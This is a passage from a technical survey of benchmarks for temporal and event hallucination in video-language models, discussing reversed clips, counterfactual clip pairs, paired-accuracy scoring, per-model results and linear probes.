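These scores are below the 33% expected from guessing because of how the correct answers are distributed. In 82% of the 1,511 pairs, neither event caused the other. A model that always predicted a causal link and guessed its direction would score 9%, and one that always predicted no link would score 82%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 14.9%, predicted a link for nearly every pair. Where a link did exist, it got the direction right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

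Models did better when asked why a person did something, with seven options to choose from. Gemini 3 Pro answered 65.7% of these questions correctly, GPT-4o 46.5% and people 94.9%. Another test paired the same kinds of question with clips in which the event did not happen, so the model should have declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 45.0% of the time and GPT-4o 68.5%. Because *Mr. Bean* is famous, models may know some of the explanations from plot summaries. Asking the questions without the video would help measure this.

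*From Vision to Language* (2026) suggests that models can often answer ordinary causal questions from common sense and a few telling frames, whereas questions about order require keeping track of the sequence. Wording can also affect a model's answers. Without any visual input, both models tested in the paper strongly preferred captions with "before" to captions with "after", so a fair test has to balance the two words.

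*What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?* (2025) uses only still images, paired with captions that mention the same events and differ only in which one caused the other. Recognising objects and activities is therefore not enough to tell the captions apart, though common sense may still favour one direction.

Pairs of clips with the same outcome but different causes can test whether a model understands the cause or only recalls a familiar routine. Suppose a lamp goes out in two clips, once because someone presses the switch and once because a dog pulls out the plug. Naming the switch both times would show recall. Correct answers for both clips would be better evidence of understanding, provided that the question and the final frame are the same in each.

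## Reversed clips

Rearranged recipes contain cuts, so a model may do badly on them because of the cuts rather than the order. Reversing a clip avoids this problem because the movement stays smooth, and a script can reverse any video.

The reversed clip contains the same frames as the original:

$$V = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T), \qquad V^{R} = (x_T, \dots, x_2, x_1)$$

A model that ignores frame order therefore has to answer a question the same way for $V^R$ as for $V$. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *ORDO* that if a set of unordered frames is equally likely under two answers, no method that ignores order can choose between them better than by always giving the more common answer.

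Suppose a clip shows a ball rolling to the left and the question is which way it is rolling. The correct answer is "left" for the original clip and "right" for the reversed one. A model that ignores order gets exactly one of the two right, so its accuracy is 50%. Its paired accuracy, the share of pairs on which both answers are right, is zero, whereas random guessing would give 25%.

A reversed clip has its own correct answer if the question is about something that changes with direction, while a shuffled clip usually has none. A ball rolling at constant speed has the same speed when the clip runs backwards, so a question about its speed would not test whether the model tracks order. The sampler also has to pick the same frames in both directions. Rahman ensured this in the 2026 audit of temporal benchmarks by reversing the frames after sampling them.

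### What a clip shows when it runs backwards

Reversal has different effects on different clips:

| Type of clip | Played forwards | Played backwards | What a question about it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible movement | A car moves left | The car moves right | Whether the model sees the direction of movement |
| Opposite event | A woman opens a door | She closes it | The same, and whether the model favours the more common event |
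| Impossible event | A candle burns down | The candle grows back | Whether the model reports a change that its prior strongly disfavours |

For reversible movement, the prior often favours neither answer, so errors mostly show that the model cannot follow the direction. For a burning candle, the prior favours "shorter", so the correct answer to "Is the candle getting shorter or taller?" matches the prior in the original clip but contradicts it in the reversed one.

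The boundaries between kinds of reversed clips are not sharp. A car usually drives in the direction it faces, so even a single frame filmed from the side suggests which way it is moving, but in the reversed clip it moves backward. *YoCausal* (2026), which studies video generators, contrasts a cruising car with a hammer shattering a vase. Both clips look somewhat abnormal in reverse, but only the reversed vase clip shows an effect before its cause.

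Opposite events avoid most of this strangeness. A pilot study in *ArrowGEV* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the description of an event, such as "opening a door", and asked it to find when the event happened. In the reversed video the door closes instead, yet the model still marked a stretch that overlapped with the reversed event. The request implies that the event is somewhere in the video, and the stretch with the door is the closest match, which weakens this result as evidence of hallucination. The test would be fairer if it explicitly let the model answer that the event does not occur.

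### HallusionBench's reversed sequences

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes an early hallucination test with reversed footage. Most of its 1,129 questions are about still images, but 170 are about short sequences of video frames, 69 about original sequences and 101 about edited ones. Reversing the frames turns a disappearance into an appearance, or a car that is parking into one that is leaving.

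The model answers the same yes/no question about each version, and the strictest score gives credit only if every answer is correct. Across the whole benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4V earned 31.4% on this score, against 15.6% for random answers. Video was among the hardest categories, and Guan and colleagues conclude from their examples that GPT-4V could not tell the original order from the reversed one.

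They also try to diagnose why a model failed. If the model is right about the original and gives the same answer to the edited version, they attribute the error to "language hallucination", meaning that the model's stored knowledge has overridden what it was shown. This is reasonable for an edited map, because the edit is visible in the picture. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a reversed sequence, because a model with no expectations about parked cars would also give the same answer twice if it could not perceive the order of the frames.

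Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection in the paper that introduced EventHallusion. They argue that reversed clips can depart from natural video because some events don't make sense backwards. A model might fail on these clips but handle ordinary events well. The objection is strong for a candle that grows back, but much weaker for a car that leaves a parking space, since that also happens in natural video.

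A later benchmark, MHBench, adds an incomplete version of each action to the original and reversed ones. According to the survey *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), it has 1,200 videos, grouped in sets of three with one of each version. The incomplete version can reveal when a model reports an action as soon as it recognises the beginning.

### Which benchmarks depend on direction

Reversing clips can also test the benchmarks. If a model scores about the same when every clip runs backwards, either the questions do not depend on direction or the model does not use it.

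Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, measured this with three open models of about seven billion parameters. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the probabilities $p$ that a model gave the options when it saw the original clip, and the probabilities $\tilde p$ when it saw the reversed one. Their temporal divergence score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

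$$\mathrm{TDS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{\tilde p_k}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options. The score is zero if reversal changes nothing. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two options. If reversal swaps them, the score is 0.83. If reversal only moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the model still picks the same option but the score is 0.09, so the measure can detect a loss of confidence that accuracy would miss. Before computing it, Xue and colleagues dropped questions that the models answered better with the reversed clip.

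The table gives the average divergence for six sets of questions and the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy on altered clips is still measured against the answers for the original clips.

| Benchmark | Divergence | Original | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITATECS | 0.04 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| NExT-QA | 0.07 | 81.5 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Video-MME, short clips | 0.11 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 69.6 |
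| Vinoground, choice of caption | 0.41 | 61.1 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| TempCompass | 0.46 | 73.9 | 57.2 | 65.2 |
| TVBench | 0.55 | 54.7 | 33.7 | 42.3 |

VITATECS and NExT-QA are both meant to test understanding of time, yet Qwen2.5-VL's score drops by less than two points on either when the clips are played backwards. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the order of events.

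On the lower three sets, reversing the frames lowers scores more than shuffling them does, and the Vinoground results suggest why. The model chooses between two captions, so chance is 50%. It scores at chance with shuffled frames but well below chance with reversed ones. It must be picking up the reversed order, which often makes the other caption the better description. Some of the answers marked wrong in the "reversed" column are therefore correct for the altered clip.

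The divergence score measures how much the tested models' answers change, so a question that requires attention to direction will still get a low score if the models ignore direction. The score also doesn't show whether an answer moved towards the reversed event or towards an unrelated option.

### Telling forwards from backwards

Xue and colleagues then built a benchmark of their own, AoTBench, named after the "arrow of time", the one-way direction in which events normally unfold. It has three parts:

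- **Playback direction.** The model sees a clip forwards and backwards, separated by two seconds of black, and has to say which of the two is reversed. There are 144 questions on clips from ReverseFilm and 500 on clips from UCF101, a collection of human actions.
- **Captions.** The footage comes from RTime, a collection of videos whose reversed versions have captions of their own. In one video, someone installs a light bulb, and in reverse the same person removes it. The model either picks the right caption for a clip or the right clip for a caption.
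- **Direction-sensitive questions.** These are 1,800 questions from existing benchmarks, selected for high divergence.

| Model | Direction, ReverseFilm | Direction, UCF101 | Pick the clip | Pick the caption | Direction-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.4 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
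| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 66.6 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50.0 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 46.2 |

Several open models gave the same answer to every question about playback direction, so their scores of 50.0% and 51.6% reflect only how often that answer was correct.

Qwen2.5-VL does noticeably better at picking a caption than at judging playback direction, so it gets some information about direction from the video. The caption task states the two possible events in words, whereas the playback task requires the model to work out what would be normal and compare that with the video. Mislabelling a reversed clip as forward also differs somewhat from an order hallucination, because a model could correctly describe milk rising from a bowl into a jug and still not identify the footage as reversed.

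Free descriptions test for hallucination more directly. In an example from Xue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL described both a clip and its reversal as "unwrapping". They suggest that a preference for the more common event may be partly responsible. A model that ignored frame order would also describe both clips the same way, even without that preference, so this pair does not distinguish between the two explanations.

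### A human baseline

Even people can't tell whether some clips are playing forwards or backwards. A person swinging back and forth looks much the same either way, and a benchmark full of such clips would make models look worse than they are. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, avoid this by starting from a human perception experiment by Hanyu and colleagues (2023). Ten people watched 360 everyday clips of three seconds each, once forwards and once backwards, on different days. They misjudged 9% of the forward clips and 39% of the reversed ones.

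People, too, tend to assume that a clip runs forwards. They did worst on clips of back-and-forth movement, judging the direction correctly 61% of the time overall. Matta and colleagues removed those clips and kept only ones on which people largely agreed. The remaining 212 clips show things such as people walking forwards, objects falling, explosions, and hands dividing or adding material. Their benchmark, AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, includes each clip in both directions, for a total of 424 videos.

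Its human baseline is 89.2%. That figure is a little flattering, because the selection favoured clips that people had judged correctly. The best model result, 61.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is still far lower. The published scores also make it possible to work out approximate accuracy for each direction:

| | Forward clips | Reversed clips | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 81 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, low reasoning effort | 80 | 42 | 61.1 |
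| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 54 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 16 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 16 | 52.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 22 | 82 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 is almost as accurate as people on forward clips, but only because it calls nearly everything forward. Cosmos-Reason1, whose developers trained it on reversed clips, tends to call clips reversed and catches as many reversals as people do. Neither score means much without the model's accuracy on clips played in the other direction. With 424 videos, differences of two or three points between models could easily be noise.

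A shortage of frames does not fully explain the models' errors, since GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with two frames per second and only 60.6% with all 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 61.1% to 58.7% with a larger reasoning budget. One reversed clip shows two men arm-wrestling, with an arm rising from an almost pinned position. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted to reason step by step, identified the match, described how such matches normally go and concluded that the clip ran forwards. Gemini detected that the arm was moving the wrong way.

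These models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a newer video-language model around an encoder that processes frames jointly, and trained it to recognise playback direction on a different set of clips. It scored 98.1% on AoT-PsyPhyBENCH, above the human baseline. Small classifiers trained on the output of two frame-by-frame Qwen encoders stayed at chance. Sixteen frames therefore contain enough information to judge direction, but many models may have trouble extracting it.

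### Clips that are already reversed

Asking a model for the playback direction reveals a bias towards "forward", but not whether that bias affects its descriptions of events. Rahman tested this with 95 TempCompass clips that are reversed videos. The models received these as normal videos, with nothing in the prompt about reversal, and each clip had its own correct answers. The questions were about how something was changing or which way it was moving. Rahman compared the results with those for the same questions about the original clips, almost 300 in all.

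One TempCompass clip is a time-lapse of a construction site played in reverse. The building comes down, so TempCompass counts demolition as correct. The models answered that it was "being constructed", which is an order hallucination.

Some wrong answers would match the forward event by chance. If the options for this clip were "being constructed", "being demolished" and "being renovated", a model choosing a wrong option at random would pick "being constructed" half the time. Across all the questions the models got wrong, random wrong choices would match the forward event about 37% of the time.

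| Model | Original clips | Reversed clips | Errors naming the forward event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 79 | 56 | 73 |
| Molmo2-8B | 79 | 57 | 73 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 78 | 56 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 80 | 47 | 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 56 | 75 |
| PerceptionLM-3B | 73 | 55 | 59 |
| PerceptionLM-1B | 67 | 46 | 31 |

Most models' accuracy falls from about 79% to 56% when clips are reversed. For the Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL models, 68% to 75% of the wrong answers are the event shown when the clip plays forward, about twice the rate expected from random errors. Qwen3-VL-8B got 132 of 297 questions about reversed clips wrong, and 99 of those answers were the forward event, compared with about 48 expected by chance.

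The effect was stronger for changes of state than for movement. Qwen3-VL-8B named the forward event in 94% of its errors on questions about attribute changes, compared with 65% on questions about direction. That fits a prior, since changes of state are more often one-way than movements are.

Molmo2-8B and PerceptionLM-1B lost similar amounts of accuracy on the reversed clips, 21 to 22 points, but they made different errors. Molmo2-8B named the forward event in 73% of its errors, while PerceptionLM-1B did so in only 31%, slightly below the random rate. Most of Molmo2-8B's errors therefore described what normally happens, whereas PerceptionLM-1B's seem to reflect confusion. Rahman notes that the smaller model may lack the expectation of the normal event, or may understand too little of the reversed clips for that expectation to show.

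### Scoring against both answers

A fall in accuracy is even harder to interpret when the tester marks answers about a reversed clip against the original key, as in the table of benchmarks above. The model may be confused, or it may have correctly described the reversed event. Rahman therefore scores each answer against both keys:

$$E = \frac{N_{\text{forward}}}{N}, \qquad F = \frac{N_{\text{reversed}}}{N}$$

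Here $N$ is the number of questions about reversed clips, $N_{\text{forward}}$ is the number of answers that name the event in the original clip, and $N_{\text{reversed}}$ is the number that name the event in the reversed clip. All other answers are distractors, so their share is $1 - E - F$. $F$ is high if the model answers from the video, and $E$ is high if it answers from its prior. If it does neither consistently, its answers are spread over all the options.

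This works only when the answer changes predictably and both answers are among the options. Three TVBench tasks meet the condition. One asks which way an object moves in a computer-generated scene, one asks which scene changes into which, and one asks which of two actions comes first or last. Rahman devised the scoring mainly to study clips whose frames conflict with their position codes, but it is just as useful for plain reversal:

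| Task | Model | Original clip, correct | Reversed clip, reversed event ($F$) | Reversed clip, forward event ($E$) | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of movement | Qwen3-VL-4B | 47 | 63 | 6 | 31 |
| | Molmo2-4B | 70 | 65 | 3 | 32 |
| Change of scene | Qwen3-VL-4B | 86 | 78 | 22 | – |
| | Molmo2-4B | 89 | 78 | 22 | – |
| Order of actions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 81 | 57 | 43 | – |
| | Molmo2-4B | 83 | 62 | 38 | – |

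When clips were reversed, Molmo2-4B named the new direction of movement 65% of the time, almost as often as it had named the old one in the original clips (70%). It had trouble with the order of actions, where it chose the new order 62% of the time, down from 83% on the original clips and not far above the 50% expected by chance with two options. Marking the reversed clips against the original key would misleadingly show a larger fall on direction (70% to 3%) than on action order (83% to 38%).

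The contrast fits the difference between reversible movement and everyday actions, which often look odd in reverse, but it does not prove that a prior is responsible. With only two options, every wrong answer names the forward event, so $E$ and $F$ add up to 1 and there are no distractors to reveal confusion. The four-option movement task has distractors, but each option combines a vertical and a horizontal direction, and the forward answer is wrong on both. A model that sees only one direction correctly will therefore pick a distractor, which keeps $E$ low. A good item for detecting a prior has at least three options, including a distractor that is as similar to the reversed event as the forward event is.

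Reversal can also change how hard a clip is for reasons unrelated to priors. Qwen3-VL-8B got the direction of movement right for 38% of the original clips and 79% of the reversed ones. Many of the objects slide into view and slow down, so most of their movement comes early. Rahman found that this model relies mainly on late frames, which is where reversal puts most of that movement. The model was right on 9% of the original clips with at least 70% of the motion in the first half, but there were only 11 such clips.

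### Are reversed clips too strange to be fair?

These results answer part of Zhang and colleagues' objection. Both models in the last table followed most reversed movements and scene changes, so reversal does not make video unreadable in general. Confusion also does not fully explain the errors on the TempCompass clips. A model that could not interpret the reversed footage should spread its errors over the wrong options, as PerceptionLM-1B did, but the stronger models chose the forward event about twice as often as they would have if their errors were random.

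The strangeness of a reversed clip could still contribute indirectly. If a model cannot easily interpret a building that neatly dismantles itself, the evidence from the video is weaker and the model relies more on its prior, which favors the forward answer. Reversed clips cannot show how often the same model would misreport an ordinary demolition. A tester could check this by asking the same question about real demolitions and reversed construction films. If the model did well on the real demolitions and poorly on the reversed films, the unusual footage would largely explain the errors.

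A single frame can also suggest the forward answer. A crane above a half-finished tower suggests construction whichever way the clip runs, and Rahman points out that a model which answers from one frame will give the forward answer for this reason alone. Qwen3-VL-8B could correctly answer over 40% of the attribute questions he examined from one frame of the original clip. Some of the forward answers may therefore come from recognising a construction site rather than from an expectation about the direction of time. Checking each question with single frames, as for order questions, reduces this problem.

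People misjudge some reversed clips, so a model that fails on an unfiltered set may be making the same mistakes they do. A filtered set like AoT-PsyPhyBENCH is therefore a fairer comparison.

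## Pairs of clips that share a scene

Reversing a clip reverses everything in it, and some reversed clips look strange even to people. A counterfactual pair avoids this by showing two events that could both happen in the same place. The clips share a scene and its objects but differ in the action or the order of actions, and the tester asks the same question about each. For example, if a woman rides a bicycle in one clip and pushes it in the other, the answer to "Is she riding the bicycle?" is "yes" for the first clip and "no" for the second.

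Both clips show the same scene and objects, so only the action can justify a change of answer. A model that ignores the video gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one clip right. A model that recognises the woman and the bicycle and infers from them that she is riding it also gets exactly one right, and the blind condition can miss this error.

### Paired accuracy

Accuracy on single items does not show this failure. On 100 such pairs, a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% of the 200 items right, but its paired accuracy is 0%. A paired accuracy well below the 25% expected from guessing therefore suggests that a model tends to give both clips the same answer.

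Single-item scores do limit what the paired score can be. If a model is right on a share $a$ of the "yes" items and a share $b$ of the "no" items, its paired accuracy $P$ satisfies

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

The lower limit holds because at most $(1-a)+(1-b)$ of the pairs can contain an error. A model that answers 80% of each kind of item correctly could get between 60% and 80% of the pairs right, and would get 64% if its errors on the two kinds were independent.

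VideoHallucer also scores pairs, but it keeps the clip and changes the question. For a cooking clip about corn dogs, the Wang and colleagues dataset has a basic question about placing the corn dogs in oil (yes) and a hallucinated one about frying potato until golden brown (no). The first four rows below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last two from Gong, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beneath the Scores*:

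| | Basic | Hallucinated | Average of the two | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0 | 88.8 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 74.2 | 74.7 | 53.3 |
| PLLaVA-34B | 90.8 | 50.8 | 70.8 | 45.0 |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1 | 20.3 | 57.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.6 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 49.6 |
| EVA | 88.3 | 45.8 | 67.0 | 39.1 |

Video-LLaVA beats people on the basic questions because it answers "yes" to nearly everything. GPT-4o's average score is 17 points higher than Video-LLaVA's, and its score on pairs is more than 35 points higher. Of the five systems Gong and colleagues tested, the video agent EVA had the highest basic score and the lowest hallucinated score. Models can also be biased toward "no". *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) reports models that do well on false statements about films and badly on true ones, which again inflates simple accuracy.

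When a pair uses one clip and two questions, a model can sometimes solve it without the video. Someone who knows how to make corn dogs could answer both questions above, since the recipe needs hot oil and no potato. Other VideoHallucer pairs are harder to solve this way. For a clip about beef tacos, one question is about draining the fat and the other is about filling the shells. Both steps are in the recipe, but the clip shows only the draining, so a model that relies on the recipe answers "yes" to both and fails. A pair with two clips and one question can never be solved from the text alone.

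### How CounterVid makes its pairs

Poppi and colleagues generate both clips in every CounterVid pair. They start from a real clip of under ten seconds and keep only the frame that best matches its caption. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model that also takes images as input, proposes several actions that could plausibly follow from that frame, then discards any that are infeasible, unclear or too similar to another. For each remaining action, an image editor alters the frame to show the result, such as a tipped bowl and spilled popcorn. If the edit fails Claude's check, the editor tries again, up to a limit of five attempts. A video generator, Wan 2.2, then fills in the movement between the original and edited frames to produce a clip of about three seconds.

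All clips made from one frame therefore start the same way but end differently. For questions about order, Poppi and colleagues join several of these clips in one order and then in another. Each join resets the scene, so the popcorn is back in the bowl when the next action starts. A model therefore can't infer the order from the opening frame, which is the same whichever action comes first, or from the state of the scene at the start of a later clip. The last frame of the sequence still shows which action came last.

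The test set has 2,910 items. None of them shares a starting frame with the roughly 26,000 pairs that the same pipeline supplies for preference tuning.

To check the labels, ten people reviewed each of 300 test items. They judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. The share judged correct was highest for multiple-choice items, at 95.0%, and lowest for items that ask for a full ordering, at 81.1%, though the sample had only 43 ordering items. Each ordering item contains several clips, and one bad clip can invalidate the whole item. If wrong labels are spread randomly across items, about one pair in ten contains at least one, and a model that made no perceptual errors would be marked wrong on those pairs.

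The reviewers' judgements led to 46 flagged items, and in 39 of them the intended action did not appear properly. In one clip, someone is supposed to slide a sheet of graph paper, but the paper stays where it is. A model that correctly reports no sliding would lose the point.

The check may also be too lenient. Reviewers saw the intended answer, which makes it easier to agree with. When an item had two clips and one answer, they compared the answer only with its intended clip, so they would have missed cases where it also fitted the other clip. The 87.8% measures agreement with the labels and can't serve as a human score on the test.

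### CounterVid's base scores

These are the scores, in per cent, before any training on CounterVid:

| Model | Order, free answer | Full ordering | Order, yes/no | Action, free answer | Action, multiple choice | Action, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.8 | 1.6 | 48.9 | 28.0 | 48.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 16.5 | 57.8 | 55.1 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| InternVL3-9B | 66.3 | 13.2 | 53.0 | 49.9 | 65.3 | 75.4 |
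| InternVL3-14B | 68.3 | 15.9 | 63.3 | 54.4 | 66.8 | 72.7 |

On yes/no questions, all four models recognise single actions better than they judge order, and the smallest model judges order no better than guessing. The full-ordering column is harder to interpret. In that task, the model receives numbered actions in no particular order and has to return their numbers in the right sequence. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time with three actions and less than 1% with five. The published examples include both lengths, so a score of 16.5% could be close to chance or well above it.

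Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scores 70.3% when it describes the order in its own words. Either the scoring of free answers is lenient, or the model can describe the order correctly more often than it can give it as a list of numbers. If the second explanation is right, the low full-ordering score would overstate how often the model hallucinates an order.

Poppi and colleagues score every item separately, so their results don't show how often a model gets both items in a pair right. If each "yes" item has a "no" partner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 78.2% on yes/no questions about actions could mean that it gets both right in anywhere from 56% to 78% of pairs. For its 57.8% on order, the range is 16% to 58%. At 16%, the model would usually be giving both sequences the same answer. Scoring the existing answers in pairs would give the actual figures without any new clips.

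### VidPair-Halluc

*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced VidPair-Halluc, a larger set of generated pairs released in June 2026. It has 2,000 videos, each 15 seconds long, and 11,523 questions. A language model writes a three-sentence story with a gap for the action, and three actions that fit the gap. For example, a woman might choose a dress in one version and fold it in another. An image generator and an image editor produce the key frames, and a video generator turns each sentence into a five-second clip. Each clip starts from the last frame of the previous one, so the story continues across the joins, unlike in CounterVid.

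In a video-level pair, the two videos tell different versions of the story against nearly the same background. For a time-level pair, Huang and colleagues reverse each clip and the order of the clips, so the second video is the first one played backwards. Time-level pairs therefore share the problems of reversed footage. Huang and colleagues make a further set of pairs by replacing or masking individual clips within a video.

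The main yes/no score combines two measures. Let $q$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both videos in a pair, which is paired accuracy, and $v$ the share of videos for which it answers every question correctly. With $N_q$ question pairs and $N_v$ videos, the score is

$$\text{wAcc} = \frac{N_q\, q + N_v\, v}{N_q + N_v}$$

The last column below shows by how many percentage points a model's share of "yes" answers exceeds the correct share:

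| | wAcc | Excess of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.3 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.4 | +1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7 | +14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | +11.0 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 19.5 | −45.0 |

The models from early 2026 score far above GPT-4o and about 10 to 20 points below people, with almost no bias towards either answer. These scores combine all types of pair, so they don't show whether order is harder to judge than action. Stronger models have appeared since.

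Scores near the bottom of the table need careful interpretation. ShareGPT4Video answered "no" far too often here but "yes" to almost everything on EventHallusion, so response bias evidently depends on the questions as well as the model. If every pair had one "yes" and one "no", a model with so few "yes" answers could get at most about 10% of the pairs right, yet ShareGPT4Video scored 19.5%. The measure $v$ may explain the difference, because a model that always answers "no" gets full credit for any video whose correct answers are all "no". Reporting $q$ alone would remove this credit, as long as the correct answers within each question pair differ.

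Huang and colleagues also found that models did worse when the video changed than when only the wording changed. This is consistent with the weakness of VideoHallucer's pairs, since a model can solve some of them from the text alone.

### Pairs found in real footage

VidHalluc's action task uses pairs of confusable real clips instead of generated ones, which Li and colleagues found in the same way as for its sequence task. Each pair had to have a similarity above 0.9 under CLIP or SigLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. The model being tested must answer a question such as "Is the prominent action in the video cleaning the sinks?" correctly for both clips.

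GPT-4o scored 81.2% on these pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro 75.3%, Video-LLaVA 26.8% and people 95.1%. Video-ChatGPT scored 9.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it tends to give both clips the same answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B scored 26.6% on the pairs and 77.6% on multiple-choice questions about the same kind of clip. Li and colleagues argue that the answer options help by letting a model compare similar actions. The options also prevent a model from simply answering "yes", which could explain much of the gap between the two scores.

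These clips are real, so they avoid the errors that occur when a generator fails to show an action. The labels still had errors because a language model extracted the actions from captions. People corrected 939 of VidHalluc's 8,250 action questions, or 11%, which is close to the share of CounterVid labels that reviewers found wrong or ambiguous. The VidHalluc corrections covered the whole dataset.

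Using real clips means giving up control over the scene. VidHalluc's low DINOv2 threshold selects pairs that look different, whereas the starting frames of most VidPair-Halluc pairs have an average DINOv2 similarity of 0.94. The two benchmarks compute similarity differently, but their aims are clearly opposite. A model could tell two VidHalluc clips apart by the room or the camera angle, and those differences could also cause wrong answers.

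Most models score much lower on VidPair-Halluc than on VidHalluc, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to the controlled backgrounds. Human scores also drop, from 95.1% to 74.3%, so some of the difficulty must come from something that also affects people, such as unclear generated clips or the stricter scoring.

*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) matches the words of the captions instead of the scene. It has 500 pairs of real clips, mostly under ten seconds, and the two captions in each pair use the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes a man eating and then watching TV, and the other describes him watching TV and then eating. GPT-4 wrote the captions, and the researchers searched for clips to match. The clips in a pair usually come from different videos, so they may show different men in different rooms.

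The text score requires the model to pick the right caption for both clips. The video score requires the right clip for both captions, and the group score requires all four answers:

| | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning | 59.2 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 38.2 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 48.4 | 35.2 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 50.4 | 32.6 | 17.4 |
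| GPT-4o without frames | 10.0 | 24.6 | 2.0 |

Without any frames, GPT-4o tends to pick the likelier caption for both clips. Paired scoring gives no credit for this, so its text score falls below the 25% expected from guessing. The paper puts chance for the group score at 16.7%, which is correct for a system that rates how well each clip matches each caption. A language model that guesses on four separate two-way questions gets all four right 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. Qwen2-VL-72B's group score of 17.4% is well above that 6.25% baseline.

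Models did better on pairs in which the background or camera view changes with each event than on pairs that depend on small changes in an action. Pairs that share a scene, like CounterVid's, lack those background and camera changes, which is one reason to expect lower scores on them.

### When the clips differ in more than the action

Clips that start with the same frame may not share a scene throughout. Huang and colleagues measured similarity only between the clips' first frames, so the background could drift later, although human reviewers removed pairs in which they saw this. Poppi and colleagues found no scene changes among their 46 flagged items, but 18 had visible artefacts, such as an animal whose anatomy changes.

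Artefacts are less useful as a shortcut here than in a test that mixes real and generated clips. Both halves of a pair come from the same generator, so recognising generated footage does not reveal the answer. An artefact helps only if it is associated with a particular action, for instance if running distorts legs more than standing does. Pairs that swap the order of the same clips reduce this risk further, because both halves contain the same artefacts except for any at the joins.

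CounterVid's edited end frames show the result of the action, so a model may be able to recognise the action from the last frame without following any movement. This is still a fair test of event hallucination, since the model has to look at the clip, but it may be a weak test of motion perception. Giving a model only the last frame of each clip would show how many of the action items depend on movement.

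## Whether the event was missed or overridden

A model that gives the same answer to both clips in a counterfactual pair is wrong about one of them, but its answers don't show why. Suppose a woman pushes her bicycle and the model answers that she is riding it. The model may have missed the event, so that its internal representation of the clip doesn't separate pushing from riding. Or it may have registered the pushing but given it less weight than its prior. T V and colleagues call the first case an encoding failure and the second a prior override.

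Both produce the same wrong answer. The prior-answer share of errors cannot separate them, because the error is the usual event in both cases.

Whether the event was missed or overridden matters when preference tuning freezes the vision encoder and changes only the later parts of the model. Such training can teach the language model to give more weight to evidence it already receives. But if the encoder produces the same tokens for pushing and riding, the language model can reduce its training loss only through the text, for instance by answering "no" more often. Temporal order is an intermediate case, because the language model may still be able to infer it by comparing frames.

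### Linear probes

To look for a signal inside a model, researchers often use a linear probe. They run clips through the frozen model, record the vector $\mathbf{x}$ that it computes at some stage, and train a very simple classifier on those vectors:

$$\hat y = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$$

The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight from $\mathbf{w}$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and uses $\sigma$ to turn the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the clip runs forwards. Only $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ change during training. If the classifier beats chance on new clips, the vector contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A more powerful classifier might do some of the processing needed to extract the information itself, so *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of video encoders, uses linear ones.

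The information may be present even when the score is at chance, since it may have a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. A high score also does not prove that the model uses the information.

### REVEAL's probes

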